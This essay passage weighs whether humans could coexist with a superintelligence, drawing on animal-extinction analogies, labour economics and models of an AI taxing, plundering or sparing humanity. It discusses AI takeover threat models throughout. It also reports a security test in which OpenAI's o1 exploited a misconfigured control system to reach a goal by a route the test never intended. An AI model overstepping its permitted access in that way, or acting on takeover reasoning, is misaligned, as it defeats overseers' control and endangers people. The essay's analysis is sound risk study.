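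### Which traits helped, and do humans have them?

Four traits seem to have helped animals survive the spread of humans.

- *Small bodies.* Small animals need little food and can live in cracks. The German cockroach is 10 to 15 millimetres long. An adult human usually weighs more than 44 kilograms, and so belongs with the large animals.
- *Fast breeding.* A fast-breeding species recovers from losses and evolves quickly. Humans have few children and take some 15 to 20 years to grow up, much like other great apes.
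- *A broad diet and a tolerance for change.* Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile*, linked the success of one Argentine ant colony in Japan over its rivals to the range of its diet. Humans do very well here, since they eat almost anything and live from the Arctic to the Sahara, though rice, wheat and maize supply nearly half of their calories.
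- *Little overlap with what people want.* Nobody hunts ants for meat on the scale that people hunted mammoths, and an ant colony can live in a garden without getting in the way of the gardener. Fiji's ants were worse off because they needed undisturbed forest on islands where people were clearing it.

The first three traits belong to the animal, but the fourth depends equally on the newcomer, so one can't simply look up how humans would score on it. A superintelligence wouldn't want to eat people or their crops, so it would lack the motive that probably led humans to wipe out the moa. It might want land and electricity, though, and the case for coexistence depends on it getting them elsewhere.

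The link between these traits and survival also has many exceptions. The Rocky Mountain locust was small, bred fast and ate almost any plant, yet it went extinct. Bison are huge, and hunters reduced tens of millions of them to perhaps a thousand or fewer, but they survived because some people decided to save them.

Humans have one great advantage that isn't on the list, which is that they can hear about a danger and change what they do the same week. A cockroach population becomes resistant to a poison only after the poison has killed most of its members. This ability to adjust quickly is how humans came to live in so many climates without evolving into separate species. It would surely help against a slow or careless newcomer, but a superintelligence would by definition be better at it than we are.

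### Choosing which animals to count

People often estimate how likely something is by asking how often it has happened in similar cases. The set of cases they choose is called the *reference class*, and most things belong to many of them. An insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live gets one answer from the records of smokers and another from the records of runners. The logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century, and there is still no general rule for choosing the right class.

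Humans facing a superintelligence could belong to any of these classes:

| Reference class | What happened as humans spread |
|---|---|
| All ants | About 20 quadrillion are alive today |
| Ants unique to Fiji | About 79 percent of the 88 species have declined |
| Genera of animals over 44 kilograms | At least 97 of about 150 had disappeared by 10,000 years ago |
| Great apes other than humans | All seven species survive, and all are endangered |
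| Other kinds of human in the past 100,000 years | None of at least four survives |

Someone who compares humans to the animals in the first row will be far more optimistic than someone who picks the last row. Humans are most like the animals in the bottom three rows in body size and breeding, so choosing ants as the comparison needs some other justification.

The usual explanation is the size of the gap in intelligence. Some defenders of coexistence argue that competition is fiercest between near equals, which would explain why Neanderthals vanished and ants didn't. On this view, if a superintelligence were as far above us as we are above ants, the first row of the table would be the right comparison.

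Ants are much less intelligent than people and need very different things, and either difference could have saved them. Moa were also much less intelligent than people, but they were large and good to eat, and they died out quickly. Ants therefore probably owe their survival mostly to their size and needs, not to the gap in intelligence. If so, humans can take little comfort from the comparison, because they are large and need farmland.

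### The animals nobody mentions

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging only from the cases that survived because the others are out of sight. A business writer who studies only successful companies makes this mistake by concluding that taking risks leads to success, since the risk-takers who went bankrupt are left out.

The ant and cockroach comparison is open to the same objection. People think of these animals because they see them in the kitchen, but they never see moa, which are extinct. Anyone who checks only living species will always conclude that weaker species survive alongside stronger ones.

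Liu and colleagues sequenced ants collected in Fiji in recent decades, so a species that died out 1,000 years ago couldn't appear in their results. The true losses may be worse than their figure of 79 percent in decline. Mauritius has the same gap in its record, because nobody surveyed the ants of its lowland forest before settlers cut the forest down.

There is also an opposite bias, towards dramatic extinctions. Warnings tend to use these, although the great majority of species that humans have encountered are still alive. Mammoth and moa bones last for thousands of years and attract museum visitors, while an extinct beetle usually leaves nothing. Overall, many species have survived, many have declined, and extinctions have fallen most heavily on large, slow-breeding animals and on species that lived only in small areas. Humans are large and breed slowly, but they live nearly everywhere.

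### How far the record applies to a machine

The record covers thousands of weaker species, but the stronger species in every case is *Homo sapiens*, so it gives us a sample of one for how a stronger party treats weaker ones. A superintelligence could be much gentler or much more destructive than humans have been, and further studies of ants would not reveal which.

The record of how humans have treated other animals contradicts the claims that a stronger mind must wipe out a weaker one and that it would have no reason to harm a weaker one.

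Some causes of the harm humans have done to animals apply to a superintelligence better than others. Hunting for food accounts for much of the loss of large animals and has no obvious counterpart. Clearing habitat has one, because a machine that builds things needs space for them. The harm that ship rats did on Lord Howe Island would also have a counterpart if a superintelligence released other self-copying systems and didn't keep track of them.

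Speed may be the biggest difference. The German cockroach has had about 2,100 years to adapt to human buildings. At three or more generations a year, that is over 6,000 generations, which would take humans about 150,000 years. Fiji's ants have had 3,000 years to adapt to people, and most of the species unique to the islands are still declining. If machines changed the planet over a few decades, humans would have to adapt within a single generation, by learning and planning, which no animal in the record has had to do.

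## Whether humans would have anything to offer

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, disputes a common reason to doubt that a superintelligence would bargain with humans, which is that "we don't trade with ants". People who make this argument assume that ants have nothing people want, or that people could simply take it if they did. Grace replies that most of what ants could offer is labour, which people can't get by killing them.

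### What a million ants would cost

Grace lists jobs that ants could do better than people. They could clean the outsides of skyscrapers, clear buildup from pipes, carry glue to a crack inside a wall, or check a building for smoke.

Grace then works out what to pay the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises the offer to $5 a day because the ants would need some reason to give up foraging. She estimates how much work this would buy using meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony spends three weeks on a bandicoot weighing 1.5 kilograms, it moves about 70 grams a day. That is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, which a human cleaner would charge about $35 an hour to clean.

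By these rough figures, the ants would eat nearly thirty times the weight of the crumbs they picked up. But even if a colony cost ten times as much to feed, it would be a cheap way to clean the inside of a pipe.

Grace concludes that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell an ant what the job is or what it would earn, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a simple deal, in which the ants left the kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle. Even if a superintelligence had thoughts that no human could follow, it could ask people to move out of the way without explaining them.

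Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. At that point humans would be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She wonders whether AI would trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to ants. She hopes AI might become very powerful well before it can do every human job, which would leave people with niche uses for a while.

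### Animals that work without pay

Several readers replied that people can communicate with some animals and still don't trade with them. A dog understands that sitting earns a biscuit, but when a dog stars in a film, the trainer collects the fee and gives the dog a biscuit. People also breed dogs to get the kinds they want.

Honeybees are a harder case for Grace, because their work is so valuable. Beekeepers choose which queens will breed, calm the hive with smoke, and move it to crops that need pollinating. They take the honey and leave sugar syrup in its place. Usefulness has kept honeybees numerous, but the beekeeper sets all the terms. Grace's list includes ants in a similar position, since farmers have used them against crop pests since about the year 400 without negotiating with them.

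A few animals do seem to trade. Monkeys at a temple in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them for food. They manage this without language because they hold something the tourist wants and can't easily take back by force.

Trade therefore seems to require both a way to communicate and a stronger side that finds trading easier than taking. Grace gives good reasons to think that humans and AI could communicate well enough to trade, but the examples of dogs and bees suggest that a much stronger party might choose to give nothing in return.

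Another reader defends Grace with the example of mosquitoes. If people could offer them stored animal blood in return for never biting anyone, the deal would probably be cheaper than trying to exterminate them, even for people who cared nothing about mosquitoes. Better technology might make extermination cheaper, but it might make the blood cheaper too. A critic answers that people would pay for extermination once and for the blood every year. If a year's blood cost a tenth as much as extermination, extermination would be cheaper after ten years. A superintelligence that expected to last for millions of years would have even more reason to make that comparison.

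### Trading with someone better at everything

According to the standard economic principle of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, so the worse producer can still have something to sell.

Suppose that an AI and a person can each spend an hour either designing circuits or repairing cables:

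| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Designs in an hour | 1,000 | 1 |
| Repairs in an hour | 20 | 2 |
| Designs given up to do one repair | 50 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But each cable repair takes time in which the AI could have made 50 designs, while the person could have made only half a design. Both sides gain if the AI gives the person any amount between those two for each repair. Suppose it gives 10 designs, which the person can exchange for other things. In eight hours the person does 16 repairs and receives 160 designs, compared with the 8 they could have made alone. The AI saves the 48 minutes those repairs would have taken and uses them to make 800 designs. After giving the person 160, it is 640 designs better off.

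This works no matter how good the AI is at designing, as long as its time is limited. It is an answer to the claim that humans would have nothing to offer just because a superintelligence could do everything better.

But trade does not guarantee a good wage. Suppose the AI builds better robots and can now do 500 repairs an hour. It gives up only 2 designs for each repair it does itself, so it will never pay a person more than 2 designs for one, and the person's 16 repairs earn at most 32 designs. The person should still trade, since 32 is four times what they could make alone. But if a day's food costs 100 designs, they will starve unless they have some other income.

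In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) objects to arguments that rely on comparative advantage. He agrees that people would probably still be able to find some kind of work, but questions whether it would pay enough to live on.

### The land and energy a person needs

Barnett's reason for expecting low wages is that AI systems which can do any job would be like an enormous number of new workers. He uses a common formula for an economy's output:

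*Y* = *A L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

*L* is the number of workers, *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker would add to output. If AI multiplies the workers and the machines but the amount of land stays fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before.

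For example, suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for machines and 0.1 for land. If workers and machines both increase a thousandfold on the same amount of land, the wage falls by half. Technology would have to double output per worker to keep wages where they were.

Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages from falling for many years, and they could even rise. But he expects progress to slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

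When all workers are human, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers die and employers then compete for the survivors. If machines can replace the dead workers, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine.

A rough calculation suggests how hard it might be for people to compete with AI for land. A person's food supplies only about 100 watts, but growing it takes a lot of land because crops turn only a small fraction of the sunlight they receive into food. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land would generate around 20 kilowatts, averaged over day and night, or 200 times the power in the person's food. That is enough to run about two of the eight-chip servers that AI companies use today. To outbid an AI for the plot, the person would have to do work worth more than the work of those servers. People could live on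 less land if they ate less meat, but that wouldn't make up a factor of 200.

One critic asks why Barnett counts AI as extra workers and not as extra machinery, since machinery has raised wages for two centuries. The answer depends on whether the machinery needs people. A power loom made a weaver more productive because somebody still had to run it. An AI that could do the whole job, including running the other machines, would be more like an extra worker.

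Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a person earns what it would cost to do the same work with computers. If one chip can replace a worker, the worker earns what that chip could have earned elsewhere. Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than they were before AI could do everything. His proof is that people could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before, so they must be doing at least as well outside it.

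However, Restrepo admits that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as farmland, which a zone without AI would still need. He thinks AI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that people would collect higher rents on the land they owned. The second reply is good, provided that people still owned the land.

Even in this more favourable model, people stop mattering much to the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of up to 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, so eight billion brains perform somewhat under 10<sup>28</sup>. Computers might eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>. The share of income that goes to workers would therefore shrink towards zero. Restrepo thinks some jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, might stay with people because growth doesn't depend on them. Fortune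 (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the economy he describes.

### Horses before and after the engine

Working horses are the closest thing to a historical test of these ideas, and for a long time new technology was good for them. From about 1750, English canals let a horse tow about 50 times as much cargo as it could pull in a cart. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, cheaper transport led people to ship so many more goods that overall demand for horses held steady or grew, though some people had expected canals to put horses out of work.

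Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as trains replaced stagecoaches. People still needed horses to carry passengers and goods to and from the station.

Then engines became small enough to fit in cars and tractors. The American total peaked at almost 26 million around 1920 and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960. In England, working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and numbered fewer than 2 million by 1924. In *Will smarter computers replace humans?*, Greenspun (2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". The horses had the same problem as the cable repairer who earns 32 designs a day when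 food costs 100.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace human workers as they had replaced horses. Two centuries of machines have not caused lasting mass unemployment, and people often cite this against such predictions, but somebody in 1900 could have made much the same argument about horses.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes a simple model of how human labour might become obsolete. One kind of technology makes workers more productive, as canals did for horses, and another kind does the work without them. People can keep their jobs indefinitely if the first kind improves fast enough. But if it improves by 1 or 2 percent a year while full automation improves by 10 percent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek likewise thinks automation might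 raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse suddenly. If so, high wages today are little evidence of what wages will be after the threshold.

Some people find it reassuring that horses didn't die out. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the remaining horses survive because people like them. They add that if humanity shrank by more than 80 percent, as the horse population did, it would be the worst event in human history, a loss of more than six billion people at today's population. They also think horses would have done even worse if somebody had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

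Recent numbers support their explanation. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* gives an estimate of 6.7 million American horses from a 2023 survey. The older counts mainly covered farms, so they aren't strictly comparable with this estimate, but horse numbers have clearly recovered since the 1960s even though horses have not returned to their former work. Most now belong to people who ride for pleasure.

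The comparison between horses and humans is less exact when it comes to mass death. American horse and mule numbers fell by 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, or about 3 percent a year. Owners sent many animals to slaughter, but breeding fewer foals could have produced a decline that slow on its own. Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so a human population that lost its jobs wouldn't shrink in the same way unless people also lost their food or chose to have smaller families.

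### What workers have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued in a 2015 article that people need not become obsolete as horses did. Their first argument is that people want some things specifically from other people, such as a coach's encouragement or the hospitality of a favourite bar. They don't rely on the idea that human wants are endless, since demand for transport has grown enormously without helping horses.

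Demand for work done by people could survive even if machines did everything else. Two people can cut each other's hair even if a robot could do it better. But they also need food, so at least one of them needs some way to get it from whoever controls the farmland. An AI that learned from human writing might also come to value things that people made, as tourists pay extra for handwoven cloth. Nobody knows whether it would, or how much it would pay.

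Their other arguments concern power, and they are stronger:

- *Ownership.* Horses couldn't own land or shares, and people can. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays a yearly dividend to residents, which came to $1,884 each in 2014. A country could do the same with the profits from AI.
- *Votes.* Alaskans approved the fund by two to one. Voters elsewhere could tax machines, restrict them or guarantee everyone an income.
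- *Bargaining and revolt.* Workers can refuse to work until their employers offer better terms, and people who are desperate enough can rise up against a government. Horses accepted the tractor, as far as anyone can tell, without protest.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own property and live on the income from it. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because wages are only one kind of income. Income from property would help many people very little, however, unless ownership became more equal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population has generally owned about 5 percent of its wealth.

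Unlike horses, people can strike, own property and vote. Strikes become weaker as machines take over more work, because a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers. People can keep their property and votes after their work is no longer needed, but only while they keep their political influence, and property rights offer no protection against someone who can ignore the courts. These differences from horses are good reasons to think people could live well with AI that obeyed human laws, but much weaker reasons to think they could live well with a superintelligence that didn't have to.

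### Would a superintelligence trade when it could steal?

Under comparative advantage, two parties do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but the stronger one might do better still by robbing the weaker. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal money, but colonists still took most of the continent.

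In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, looks for reasons why a superintelligence might hold back even if it cared nothing about people. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips from zinc that humans own. If governments can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys what it needs. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

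#### Rivals

Suppose no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People who lose everything to one of them can move part of their zinc production to another that takes less. An AI that also wants zinc next year will then take only some of what people produce, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

#### A single ruler

Even if one AI ruled everywhere and nobody could escape, people who expected to lose everything they produced would produce very little. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory has a stake in its prosperity. The AI would do better to tax people than to plunder them, as long as it cared enough about the future.

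Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, and *s* what it can take in each later year from people who have lost the will to produce. Let *T* be what it could collect every year as a tax. Finally, let δ be the value it places on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. The AI taxes people if:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose a superintelligence can either take 100 tonnes this year and 10 in each later year, or collect a tax of 40 tonnes every year. It will choose the tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

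#### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI gets only one chance to take people's zinc. People know it will steal everything if they produce plenty, so they produce only enough for their own needs, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay them first and wait for the zinc.

Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays in advance if it is patient enough. If leaving people alone is worth 30 to it and the zinc is worth 50, it pays as long as it values later delivery at 60 percent or more of immediate delivery. A less patient AI ignores people, leaving them at subsistence level. In the model, people keep their side of the bargain because otherwise the AI would seize what little they have.

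#### Why would it want the zinc from people?

The AI competes for human output in the first of these cases, lives off it in the second, and pays for it in the third. All three cases assume that human output stays worth having.

Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage. He argues that even if the AI were better at making zinc, its computing power would have more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave that work to people. But his defence leaves out the land, energy and food that the miners use.

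In the example above, plundering people is a bad idea for the AI only because it gets just 10 tonnes a year afterwards. Suppose it could take everything, remove the people, and run its own mines on the same land with little effort, producing 60 tonnes a year. It would get 100 tonnes in the first year and 60 in every later year, which is better than a tax of 40 tonnes a year however patient the AI is. Patience could make things worse for people, because a patient AI would be more willing to spend years building the mines.

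The other protections would weaken too. A rival AI would have no reason to welcome refugees whose labour it didn't need, and people couldn't gain anything by threatening to stop producing what nobody wanted. Thompson says an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal, and that people might bribe it to pollute less, but they would have to offer something it wanted.

He also argues that a superintelligence that enslaved people would have reason to give them food, education and healthcare, because these would make them more productive. By the same logic, it would have no reason to look after anyone too old or ill to work.

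Thompson has shown that great power and indifference to human welfare don't by themselves lead a ruler to destroy its subjects. His model gives grounds for hope about a period when AI is very powerful but still needs human work, though how much hope depends on how long that period lasts.

### Cheap servants

Stock thinks humans are already the best servants AI could have. He imagines a not very bright superintelligence planning to make them its minions while letting them believe the idea was their own. It would have them build power stations, memory and advanced chips, and mine rare earths, a job he describes as too messy for robots. He jokes that people are already doing all this, working late and neglecting their families to make AI more powerful, and adds that they are "pretty cheap too".

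He is right that AI depends on human labour today. But that labour is cheap for AI only because somebody else pays for it. Customers and investors pay the AI companies, which pay the builders and engineers, and almost all of these people are trying to get something for themselves. A superintelligence that wanted the world's resources for its own projects would also have to consider how much people consume. Data centres use only a few percent of the world's electricity, and people use most of the rest for their homes, factories and transport, so keeping humans as servants would mean giving up most of the electricity it could otherwise use.

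#### How long would AI need people?

Software can't keep itself running. Somebody has to mine copper, purify silicon, repair chip-making machines, replace transformers and unblock cooling pipes. If everyone stopped doing these jobs, the data centres would eventually stop too, so an AI that wanted to keep operating would have a strong reason not to harm the people who did them.

Mental work done by AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents using more efficient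 open models. Because agents can run around the clock, even 33 million of them would work as many hours as about 140 million people working 40 hours a week.

Physical work is changing more slowly. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed the advantages that people still had over machines. The mental advantages, such as common sense and coming up with useful ideas, have since shrunk a lot, while the physical ones have shrunk less. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observed that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy, and in 2026 people still do most of the work of building data centres, from pouring the concrete to connecting the cables.

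Cost may not protect these jobs for long. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* worries that humanoid robots working 16 to 20 hours a day for three years would soon cost less per hour than the American minimum wage. At 16 hours a day, such a robot would work 17,520 hours. If it worked as fast as a person, it would undercut the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour if its total cost, including power and repairs, were under about $127,000. Some humanoid robots already sell for much less than that, but they lack the skill to do an electrician's job in a half-finished building, where the work changes every day.

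Nobody can say with confidence when robots will have that skill. AI might design better robots and train them in simulation, which could shorten the wait considerably. But new factories and mines take years to build, and a chip factory relies on thousands of suppliers, many of which also need skilled people. AI could probably do nearly all office work some years before it could do without miners, builders and technicians.

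In Restrepo's model, people whose jobs AI can't yet do can earn a large premium while the rest of the economy speeds up, but they lose it once AI can do all their tasks. High pay for electricians would therefore be weak evidence that their work will always be needed, just as the record number of horses in England in 1901 didn't mean that horses would stay in demand.

The number of people an AI needs also matters. An AI that relied on ten million technicians would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers, doctors and teachers who supported them and trained their successors. That society might be large but still have far fewer than eight billion people.

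In Stock's extermination scenario, before the AI switches itself off, people have mass-produced intelligent robots to run the factories and trained them to do everything that humans now do. By then the AI doesn't need human labour, so people's usefulness can no longer protect them.

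## What it would cost to leave humans alone

A superintelligence that had no use for people might still leave them alone if doing so took almost none of its resources. Schmidhuber has remarked that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which suggests that a superintelligence might give up very little energy by leaving Earth to humans.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's orbit, it covers a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 million kilometres. Earth, with a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres, blocks a small disc of that sphere. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

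π*R*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*R* / 2*d*)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Over a year, that adds up to what the Sun gives off in a seventieth of a second.

People use very little energy compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts, 9,000 times as much. Human energy use equals one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's total output.

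The strongest reason to think that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity is that Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy. The same share of a $50,000 salary is about two thousandths of a cent a year.

Earth is less negligible if the AI wants solid material. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets and has roughly 2,500 times the mass of the main asteroid belt. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay that treats mass as raw material for computers, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass, but people have mined Earth for thousands of years, and nobody knows how to mine the Sun.

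### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replied to people who expected superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault had about $170 billion, so the equivalent share was $77. He would not send someone $77 just because he would never notice the loss.

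Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. His fortune contains about two billion sums of $77, and he could spend them on far more than two billion things.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

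The argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight rather than take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky defends this assumption by saying that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The task was to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems produces this kind of persistence.

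The o1 case is better evidence of persistence at a task than of a drive to acquire energy. His point about the AI in the woods is stronger, because restraint by most AIs would not protect anyone if one kept expanding.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system does not protect humanity by itself. But rich people give money away when they care about something. Arnault might refuse a stranger $77, yet after the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, his family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild the cathedral, which is more than a thousandth of the fortune in Yudkowsky's example. Whether a superintelligence leaves Earth its sunlight may likewise depend on how much it cares about humanity.

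### How little concern would be enough?

In his post *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that an AI that doesn't care about people at all could use both space and the Earth, as he also argues in his paper with Benson-Tilsen. When people point out that humans haven't killed all the cows, he replies that cows survive largely because nobody yet knows how to turn their atoms into something more useful than a cow.

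Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied under the post that Soares had skipped the most important question. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very faint preference about whether humans lived would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

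Soares answered that his post was only about complete indifference. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

#### Would an AI care that much?

Christiano observes that humans are the only very intelligent beings we know, and that they spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, whereas AI companies train their systems to imitate people and to seem kind, so he sees no reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans.

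Soares doubts that this sort of kindness would do people much good, because he thinks few of the many ways to care about a weaker creature would leave it alive and well. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive theirs. He says he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them grow into beings who understood friendship, which the fish might not want.

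Christiano replied that most people who tried to help a creature and found that it hated the help would try something else. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them in a direction it preferred.

Christiano makes a good case against near-certainty, though humans are only one example. His argument also requires very little, since an AI would only have to give humans a billionth of its attention. That is much easier to imagine than real goodwill, though people would find it much less pleasant to depend on.

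#### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI's extremely small motive to keep humans alive could be enough for them to survive. Christiano makes a similar argument. Greenblatt estimates that protecting humans would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach.

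One reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will choose the peach every time, unless they get tired of peaches, rather than choosing an apple one time in a hundred. Similarly, an AI could prefer a living humanity to a dead one and still want an extra galaxy more than it wants humanity to live.

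Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources, however large the absolute amount. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems true of people, who often treat killing as forbidden rather than weighing it against what they would gain. But an AI that cared only about how the universe's matter ended up, like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof, would behave like the buyer of peaches.

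An AI that acted on its weakest preferences might also act on the wrong ones. The same reader suggests that it could slightly want to make Earth beautiful, or to maximise obedience to the law, and pursue that goal in a way that killed everyone.

### How much heat people could stand

Christiano considers a ruined climate a much more plausible cause of death than collectors around the Sun. One part of that danger, waste heat, is simple to calculate. Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet with an extra source of heat warms until it radiates the extra away.

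Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this law to estimate how much a growing civilisation would warm its planet. Let *F* be the sunlight that Earth absorbs per square metre, *T* its average surface temperature, and Δ*T* the warming. Their formula can be rearranged to give *Q*, the heat that machines would have to add per square metre:

*Q* = *F* × [((*T* + Δ*T*) / *T*)<sup>4</sup> − 1]

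Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light, and Earth reflects about 30 percent of it, so *F* is about 238 watts per square metre. *T* is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. For a warming of 3 degrees, the ratio in the brackets is 291/288, and its fourth power is 1.042, so *Q* is about 10 watts per square metre.

Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, so it would have to grow about 270-fold for that heat to warm the planet by 3 degrees. The real limit is probably lower, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect it to cause about 3 degrees of warming eventually. By that measure, 100 times today's energy use would be enough.

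At last year's growth rate of 1.7 percent, energy use would take about 330 years to grow 270-fold, but it would take about eight years if machines built more machines and doubled their energy use every year.

#### Could the machines use sunlight instead?

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect energy the Sun has already delivered, whereas nuclear power and fossil fuels release energy as heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Balbi and Lingam are more cautious about solar power because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected.

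Solar power would also need a great deal of land. Ten watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface comes to about 5,100 terawatts. Panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover nearly all the world's land to produce that much, even with no gaps between them. Machines that used that much power on Earth would leave people either too hot or with nowhere to grow food.

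#### What a limit would cost the machines

Machines could probably tolerate much more heat than people and crops can. By the formula, if they tolerated 50 degrees of warming, they could use about 21 times as much energy as they could with 3 degrees. Staying within the human limit would then mean giving up about 95 percent of the energy they could use on Earth. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is so much smaller because it is a share of everything the Sun emits.

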